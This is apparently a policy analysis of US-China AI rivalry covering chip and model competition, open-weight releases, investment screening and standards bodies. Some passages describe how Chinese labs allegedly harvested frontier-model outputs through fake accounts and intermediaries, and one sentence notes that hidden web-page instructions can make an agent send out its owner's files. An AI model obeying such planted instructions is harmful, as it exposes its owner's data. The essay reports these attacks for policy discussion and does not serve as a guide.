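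In September Anthropic made a much larger accusation against Alibaba, attributing to it more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about 850 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which looks much more like automated use than a person typing. Outsiders have a harder time judging who controlled the accounts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

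The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", switched routes when a lab blocked one, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

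Some details in the advisory are flawed. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so it may have used the two models for later versions, but the dates given can't be right. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a license that permits distillation.

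The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, which is harder to support than the claim that it happened. If we guess that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, which would cost about $3 million at the current list price of Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many, so a Chinese lab still has to do most of its own training. Distillation could matter a great deal in the later stages, where good examples are scarce and expensive, but the published figures don't show how much worse the models would be without it.

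#### How China answers

When *Nature* published their paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that the model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. They said the web pages used to train its base model did include text written by OpenAI's models, which could be true of almost any recent model. Their denial doesn't cover the later accusations about other models and fraudulent accounts.

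China's commerce ministry attributes the progress of the country's AI companies as a whole to long-term basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Critics in several countries also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy for training their models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That weakens the labs' moral complaint, but it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

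Anthropic also objects to distillation on safety grounds, arguing that distilled models have frontier abilities without equally strong safeguards. But anyone with the weights of an open model can strip out its safeguards, whether or not its developer used distillation. Distillation adds to the danger mainly by making open models capable sooner.

#### What the labs have changed

OpenAI has shown customers only a summary of its models' reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In 2025 it also began asking organizations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models.

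Anthropic made larger changes this autumn. Customers can no longer edit conversation histories in ways that might get Claude to reveal its reasoning, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage system looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic limits or bans those accounts, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Zhou says the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

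Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these methods cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The help Chinese labs get may have fallen by less, because they can switch to another American company's models, which is why Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defenses. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than four weeks after the announcement, so Moonshot probably collected most of the model's training data before the announcement. If distillation matters as much as the agencies think, and the defenses work, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027.

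The defenses also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to a thousand mistakes for every million innocent cases. The federal agencies advise labs to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so a researcher flagged by mistake might get worse answers without finding out.

#### Penalties

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. The House committees also want to "impose costs" on them. Some people expected BIS to put the accused companies on the Entity List, but by mid-October it had not listed any of them for distillation. In mid-November Reuters reported that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

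The law may be part of the reason. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act lets the government sanction foreigners for significant theft of trade secrets, but a lab sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. American trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. The government would have a better case against a developer that obtained reasoning the lab keeps hidden, especially if it used false identities to do so.

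The State Department did use that act on October 19, in a case of more conventional theft. It sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They were Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded; MiraclePlus, a startup incubator that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing Google's AI trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

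China's commerce ministry protested these sanctions in a statement that Xinhua published on October 20 and some Chinese outlets dated October 21. The ministry also objected to the order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies, calling it a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security". The two measures had little to do with each other. The agencies had not accused any of the five sanctioned entities of distillation, and DHS had acted against DeepSeek over security, without citing the agencies' advisory on distillation.

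## The case for public investment and American open models

Supporters of public investment would rather outbuild China than block it. They argue that smugglers can move chips across borders and rivals can distill models, but neither can take away chip factories, power grids or thousands of trained researchers. A ban on Chinese models also doesn't give anyone a better model. Companies use Chinese models because they are good and cheap, so they will switch only to something about as good and as cheap.

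Unlike export controls, public investment also does not require cooperation from the Netherlands or Malaysia. More electricity and better researchers make a country richer even if fears about China turn out to be exaggerated, while an unnecessary chip ban only does harm.

### Factories, research, power and people

The largest American program is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It provided $39 billion to subsidize chip factories, about $11 billion for research, and a 25% tax credit for factories and equipment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. The Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $30 billion by the time President Biden left office.

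The CHIPS Act's best result so far is in Arizona, where TSMC, which won $6.6 billion in grants, began mass production in late 2024. A year later Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made at the plant, though it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The subsidy probably deserves only part of the credit. TSMC announced the plant in 2020, before the act existed, and in 2025 it raised its planned American spending to $165 billion without a larger grant, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on chips.

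Intel has done worse, delaying the opening of its Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or later after winning almost $8 billion under the CHIPS Act. In August 2025 the government took shares in exchange for the money it still owed Intel, paying $8.9 billion for just under 10% of the company, about a sixth below the market price. Taxpayers may profit from the shares, but the deal gave Intel no money beyond what the government had already promised, and Intel no longer had to reach construction milestones to receive most of it. The same month, the Commerce Department reclaimed up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, the nonprofit running the act's main research center.

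Federal AI research gets much smaller sums. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, telling the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training scientific models. The order provided no money, though the department announced more than $320 million in related investments the next month. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, has run as a pilot since January 2024. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion for it over six years. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, by more than half.

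American data centers may run short of electricity before they run short of money. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States about 49, although much of China's was solar, which produces power for only part of the day. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. Such orders cost taxpayers little, but states, towns and utilities control most of the zoning and grid-connection decisions that delay projects. The administration also undercut its own effort in December 2025 by pausing construction of five offshore wind farms, which judges later allowed to resume.

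Skilled immigration is also cheap. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Most of those who come from China seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Yet in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers abroad, initially for a year. Google can pay that for a star researcher, but a university often can't. Opponents of easier immigration can point to cases like Linwei Ding's, who stole Google's trade secrets, but screening people for sensitive jobs would address that risk more directly than a fee.

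### Why the totals don't compare

American companies spend far more on AI than the American government does. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on capital projects in 2025. At that rate, they would spend as much as the entire $39 billion CHIPS factory budget in about six weeks. In January, IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $520 billion in 2026 spending by the big American data-center companies. By February, the four companies' own plans for the year already totaled about $650 billion.

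China's figures are harder to pin down, and people often set sums side by side that measure different things.

| | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factory subsidies | $39 billion | Public money spread over several years, for many kinds of chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google | At least $350 billion | Private capital spending in 2025, worldwide and not only on AI |
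| Large Chinese cloud companies | Under $40 billion | Capital spending in 2025 by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others |
| China as a whole | Up to $98 billion | A Bank of America estimate of AI capital spending in 2025, including government projects |
| China's third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion | Capital pledged in 2024 for buying stakes in chip companies over many years |
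| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion | Capital pledged in 2025 for buying stakes in AI companies |

On these numbers, the four American companies outspent China by nine to one or by less than four to one, depending on which Chinese spenders are included. The lower Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, one of the country's biggest buyers of AI chips. A fund's pledged capital also isn't yearly spending, because the fund may take a decade to invest it. Unlike a grant, the money is meant to be recovered. Adding national and local funds together can count the same yuan twice, because some funds invest in others. The same amount of money also buys more construction in Guizhou than in Virginia.

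Much of China's support for AI is not counted in the totals of its investment funds. Luong notes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting compute. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), leading Chinese developers are surviving heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute.

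The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI across industry, science and public services. Its goal is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Luong argues that factories running cheap open models will produce data that China can use to improve its AI, and that chip controls can't stop this. That is plausible for robots, which need records of physical work that aren't on the internet. It's less clear how factory data would help a model write software.

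### How China took the lead in open models

In 2024 the leading open-weight models were still American, above all Meta's Llama. By March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), developers had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models 723 million times. A year earlier the totals were 97 million for Chinese models and 177 million for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the change.

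Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software tests can download the same model repeatedly, while a company serving millions of customers may download it once. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the totals don't show that hundreds of millions of people rely on large models like Kimi.

Other measures differ on how far the shift has gone. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many models, open-weight models handled 54% of tokens on August 25, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported a much smaller change among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. In July, 6.1% of those that pay for AI paid for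 platforms that host open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Gateway customers are the most likely to shop around, and cheap models take a larger share of tokens than of spending. Ramp's figure also leaves out companies that run the weights on their own machines.

Chinese labs had several reasons to give their models away. A lab short of chips can't serve users worldwide by itself, but American cloud companies can run its open models for them. Foreign customers who would never send their data to China may still run a Chinese model locally. Luong adds that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so a closed model would have earned less there. The Chinese government then made open models part of its policy. Luong leaves open whether the strategy reflects preference or necessity.

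OpenAI and Anthropic had more to lose, because a free model as good as their closed ones would cut into their sales. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Their incentive to keep models closed left Meta as the main American company releasing large open models, compared with at least five Chinese labs. When Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, no other American company had a comparable open model ready.

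The lead may not be permanent, though, since developers evidently adopt American models when good ones are available. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

### Proposals for an American alternative

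The researcher Nathan Lambert launched the American Truly Open Models (ATOM) Project in August 2025. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he described its goal of having at least one American lab, and preferably several, train open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. He thinks the national research resource can't produce a leading model because it divides its computing time among many small projects.

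This is cheap by industry standards. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs about $175 million, which the four big American companies will spend in under three hours at their planned 2026 rate. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips could repeat the training run of Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its size. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost. Lambert's figure is also more than a year old.

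In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million, about half of it public, to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models have since asked Trump to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use the results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. One possible source of computing power is a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A tenth of it would give a lab more than twice the compute that Lambert asked for.

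Congress has been less ambitious. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to American open models, work with their developers, and publish comparisons with models from China and other adversaries. The bill passed a House subcommittee on September 1. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a summary from his office, mentions no grants or compute. The comparisons might persuade some buyers, but they wouldn't give developers the resources to train models. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Congress of "blatant double standards" for promoting American open models while advertising the risks of foreign ones, and said Congress should collaborate instead.

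In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 200 companies and groups asked the government in July to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They acknowledged that nobody can recall weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many of them sell chips or hosting and benefit when models are free.

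In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an antitrust "safe harbor" for American labs that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Labs want this protection so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. It would not cover lawsuits over harm their models do. The reasoning about price is good. Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition among hosts pushes the price close to the cost of the computing. A schedule would also let customers plan around the next release.

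But a lab could turn down the offer, since the sales it would lose to its own free model may well be worth more than easier cooperation with its rivals. The risk evaluation could also block the models customers want most, because the models that are best at writing software tend to be good at attacking it too.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, and Amazon built its training system in 11 months, according to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026). Amazon's license allows anyone to use, modify and sell the model without paying a fee, if they follow its acceptable-use rules.

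The scores below come from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself.

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE, a public software test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
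| Price per million tokens, in and out | $1 and $3 | $2 and $10 | $4 and $20 |

Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's private tasks and loses to it on every public test shown here. Private tests are usually more trustworthy, but Amazon owns this one, sells the model, and based the tasks on its own businesses. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, but its engineers knew what kind of work they wanted the model to do.

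Ergo's price advantage is also smaller than it looks. Its list prices are half of Kimi's or less, but it cost $1.41 per private task to Kimi's $1.58, a saving of about 10%, probably because it uses two or three times as many tokens. It was still faster, averaging 14 minutes per task to Kimi's 22. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put its cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's. A company that uses Kimi for routine programming could therefore switch to Ergo without losing much, but one that uses it for scientific work would lose noticeably more.

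Other American models are further behind. On Amazon's private tasks, Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines, scored 51.3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 28.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1.

### Open releases help China too

Chinese developers can use anything Americans publish. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. An open model is also a better teacher for distillation than a closed one, because its developer can't hide its token probabilities or its reasoning.

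This creates a dilemma for supporters of American open models. A release clearly better than Kimi would attract users but also improve the models that Chinese labs can build, while a worse one would give China little but attract few users. The middle ground is a model about as good as Kimi, which could win over companies that prefer an American supplier and would hardly move China forward. Ergo is close to that level.

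The methods behind a model could matter more than its weights. Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model used its training compute 19.6 times as efficiently on code as the base model of Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025. Some of that difference comes from a year of general progress, but a lab short of chips would benefit greatly from learning the methods behind the rest. Amazon could therefore reasonably publish the weights and keep the methods secret, though that would disappoint the researchers whom the ATOM Project most wants to help.

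Chinese open models also help Western labs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes these labs using them as teachers and sources of training data. Thinking Machines is one of its examples, although the company did the first stage of training its Inkling model independently. If both countries closed their models, American startups would lose those teachers too.

### Keeping American money out of Chinese AI

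Supporters of domestic investment usually also want to stop Americans from financing Chinese competitors, which is the purpose of outbound investment screening. President Biden ordered the screening in August 2023 under emergency powers, and the Treasury Department's rule has been in force since January 2, 2025.

The rule bans American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that develop any AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Between 10^23 operations and the limit, investors may go ahead but must notify Treasury.

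In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defense bill, so a president can no longer end it by revoking an executive order. The act adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the program and extends it to several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The existing rule applies until Treasury replaces it with new regulations, which are due by mid-March 2027.

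The thresholds leave out some important companies. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the compute that would trigger the ban. On compute alone, an American could therefore have invested in Moonshot after notifying Treasury, unless the company was also developing a larger model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at about 1.5 × 10^25 by Luong's figures, is over the limit. The rule also exempts most publicly traded shares. MiniMax, one of the labs that Anthropic accused of distillation, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, and Americans can buy its shares there.

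American investors used to matter in Chinese AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they took part in 17% of investment deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Chinese state funds can replace their money, but can't easily replace their advice, their contacts and the reputation that attracted other investors. Money seems to be the smaller problem for Chinese labs, which complain about chips much more than about capital. DeepSeek, for example, was financed from the profits of a Chinese hedge fund. Screening American investment in Chinese AI is therefore a weaker constraint than chip controls, though it does the United States little harm.

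### Can investment replace denial?

Outbuilding China is an expensive way to preserve a lead in total compute, compared with denying it chips. If the United States has *R* times as much compute as China and China gains Δ*C*, the United States has to add *R* × Δ*C* to keep the same ratio. If *R* is ten and China bought all of the roughly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips that the January cap allows, Americans would have to buy nine million more than they otherwise would. At $27,000 each, that is $243 billion for the chips alone, over a third of what the four big companies planned to spend on everything in 2026. TSMC couldn't make that many extra chips in a year.

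More spending may not lengthen the American lead, measured in months, either. By Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, the four American companies outspent the large Chinese cloud companies by about nine to one in 2025. The best Chinese models were still only months behind. Chip controls were in force throughout, so this comparison can't show what American spending would have achieved without them.

If the worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, denying China technology is a poor substitute for investing in American ones. A chip ban might make the next Chinese model worse, but it wouldn't make an American one cheaper. The investigation behind the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) examined whether American strategy spares companies from having to choose between expensive American models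 and cheap Chinese ones. Investment does nothing, however, to keep chips from the Chinese military, and a good American open model is no defense against hackers, who can download it as easily as a Chinese one.

### What public money adds

The usual argument for public investment, even if private companies spend $650 billion in a year, is that companies underinvest in things whose benefits go mostly to others, such as basic research, open training data, and spare chip factories in case of a war over Taiwan. A subsidy for a data center that Microsoft would have built anyway adds no capacity.

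Studies of earlier programs mostly support this distinction. The economist Sabrina Howell compared startups that narrowly won Energy Department research grants with ones that narrowly lost. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a startup's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, but second grants of up to $1 million had little effect. Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute for International Economics reviewed 18 American industrial policies from 1970 to 2020. They rated research programs highest, above all the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found that backing a single company gave inconsistent results, which is a reason for caution about backing Intel.

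China's record is mixed too. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur found that subsidies greatly increased China's share of world shipbuilding, but they also created many small, inefficient yards, and the gains were worth much less than the subsidies cost. Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied listed Chinese companies and found little evidence that subsidies made them more productive. In AI, *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that many of the data centers local governments had rushed to support were largely unused. The total amount of China's state support therefore overstates its value, though a government that values market share over profit may accept that.

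The case for publicly funding open models is harder to make, because Amazon built Ergo without a special grant. Amazon can give the model away and still earn money when customers run it on Amazon's cloud and chips. But it could keep the next version closed, and Luong noted in March that Meta was reportedly considering this for its own flagship. Public funding could pay for a lab whose job is to keep releasing models, along with the data and code that companies have little reason to share. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did this for a national model, using public supercomputers. However, being fully open doesn't make a model competitive. Ai2's best-known models have tens of billions of weights, a small fraction of Ergo's 1.1 trillion, and a business that wants to replace Kimi will care more about size than about the training data.

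## The case for international standards and agreements with China

Standards and agreements work only if other countries accept them, whereas a government can restrict chips, ban models or fund laboratories largely on its own. Some supporters want the world to build and test AI the American way before Chinese methods become the norm. Others want Washington and Beijing to accept the same limits, because some AI disasters would hurt both countries. The Trump administration is doing a little of both, competing with China for partners while negotiating with it about accidents.

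### Who writes AI standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure for building, testing or managing a technology. Many of the formal international standards for AI come from a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set it up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American member, ANSI, is a private nonprofit, while the Chinese member is a government agency. Each of the 40 or so full members has one vote, so China has the same voting power as Luxembourg.

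A member's proposal goes ahead if two-thirds of the full members voting agree and at least five promise to send experts. The experts, most of them from companies, write drafts and revise them in response to comments from the national bodies. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the full members voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If 36 full members vote and nobody else does, ten votes against will defeat the draft. So neither China nor the United States can pass a standard alone. But the people who write the first draft have more influence than the voting rules suggest, because everyone else spends the next two years amending their text.

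The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member governments. Companies can join for a fee and propose text, but only governments can vote. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition. It added that many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, often because they lack the staff to write their own.

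### From voluntary to binding

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42's parent bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. The company has to set a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, keep records, and fix problems found in its audits. An annex lists 38 controls. An outside auditor checks the company's records and practices and issues a certificate, usually for three years, but doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025, and China had already adopted the text as a national standard.

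ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but laws, customers and trade rules can give companies a reason to follow it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, offered a legal defense to companies that followed the standard or a comparable framework and corrected their violations. A bank or ministry can require every bidder to be certified. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Those rules cover goods, so they help a robot maker more than a company selling access to a chatbot.

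International standards don't always become part of the law, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Under the Act, regulators presume that a developer following a "harmonised" European standard meets the matching legal requirement. European officials could have used the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the requirement on quality management, but they concluded that it dealt too much with risks to the company and too little with the public's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies started writing their own standard instead.

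### What influence is worth, and how much China has

Influence over telecommunications standards can earn a company royalties, because every manufacturer that follows a standard owes money to the owner of any patented method it requires. Huawei reported about $560 million in patent licensing revenue for 2022, across all its technologies. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable patents. The companies that helped write it mainly gained influence over what regulators may later call responsible and a text that fits how they already work, which saves them some compliance costs.

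China's presence in international standards bodies has grown, but it falls short of the takeover that American politicians often describe. The number of ISO committees for which China provides the secretariat rose 73% between 2011 and 2020, according to the US-China Business Council. But it started low, and in the early 2020s China still ran fewer than Germany or the United States. Holding a position is also weak evidence of whose interests prevail. The first chair of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, was Wael William Diab, who worked for Huawei at the time, while ANSI, the American standards body, ran the committee's secretariat, as it still does.

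Chinese proposals for international standards have a mixed record. ISO members voted down WAPI, China's security standard for wireless networks, in 2006. Huawei's plan for a redesigned internet, New IP, stalled at the ITU after Western governments and engineers objected to the control it might give states. Chinese companies did better with 5G. In 2016 the industry chose a Huawei-backed coding method for control signals and a Qualcomm-backed one for data. Some local governments in China pay companies up to a million yuan for leading an international standard, which encourages them to submit many proposals, not necessarily good ones. Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2023 that American companies and standards organizations were generally less worried about Chinese influence than politicians were.

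The US government is partly responsible for reduced American participation in standards work. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American engineers stayed away from meetings that Huawei attended, because their lawyers feared that discussing a draft would count as an export. BIS issued an exemption for standards work in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

### Too slow for AI?

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. A project begun when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have produced a standard for chatbots in the spring of 2026, after many customers had moved on to agents. Agents also need protection that chatbots mostly didn't. For example, hidden instructions in a web page can cause an agent to send out its owner's files, and a bank needs to know whom an agent is acting for.

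CAISI, the American testing center, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on such problems with industry. Companies had already adopted one standard on their own. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024, and within about six months both American and Chinese companies supported it without any vote by countries. The quickest way to set a standard for agents seems to be to release something useful for free. American companies are good at that, but so are the Chinese labs whose open-weight models developers download most.

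Critics are right that standards bodies can't punish anyone, and an auditor can do little more than withdraw a certificate. Regulators or customers have to enforce a standard, so it is most valuable where a large buyer insists on it. That is one reason both countries now run their own programs to attract buyers.

### The rival programs

| Program | Led by | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
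| American AI Exports Program | United States | Packages of American chips, models and security, with help from federal lenders | Exporters must still follow the chip controls |
| CAISI's standards work | United States | Tests and guidance, including for agents | Voluntary |
| Pax Silica | United States | Joint projects on chips, minerals and logistics | Little public money so far |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan and World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Training, shared technology and a seat in a new organization | Very broad aims |
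| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | United Nations | Common evidence and a forum open to every country | No power to make rules |
| Paris Call | France | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines; neither the US nor China has signed |

President Trump ordered the exports program in July 2025. Its premise is that a country whose hospitals run on American chips and models will also adopt American security practices, regardless of what standards committees in Geneva decide. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was more explicit about CAISI's task, saying in 2025 that it would help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

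Pax Silica began in December 2025 as a small group of countries with a role in the chip supply chain. Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina joined in June 2026 (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). By the end of that month it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed its statement on AI opportunity (IANS, *AI security*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). Pax Pass, one of its projects, will start in Panama and combine cargo checks with AI risk assessment to speed up shipments of AI equipment. Washington has put $50 million of foreign aid into it.

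Only ten countries, including the United States, signed the group's November declaration on securing AI supply chains, which suggests that more governments will sign a text about opportunity than one about security. The declaration created five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Washington would finance and monitor its commitments, including a proposed $250 million fund.

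In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China backed the work of ISO, IEC and the ITU, promised to share technology with developing countries and gave the UN the central role. A year later, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Its aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), which is so general that few companies would disagree. WAICO sits outside the UN system, although Chinese officials speak of the UN's central role. Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year, for developing countries, which have most of the world's population (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

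UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the founding and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's own scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The US government did not sign France's Paris Call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in November, alongside six countries, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

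### Buying from both

Many governments would rather not choose between American and Chinese AI. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, yet its national AI program built a recent version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. A university in the United Arab Emirates, another member, also built its reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen. These governments want American chips because they are the best, and Chinese models because anyone can adapt them to Thai or Arabic without asking permission.

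They also fear pressure from either supplier. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Huawei's AI chips, and the government distanced itself from it within about a day. Eighteen months later BIS's new licensing rule covered Malaysia anyway. It also covered Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO, and even Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica. A minister in Jakarta or Brasília could easily conclude from Singapore's case that joining an American program wouldn't have guaranteed a supply of chips.

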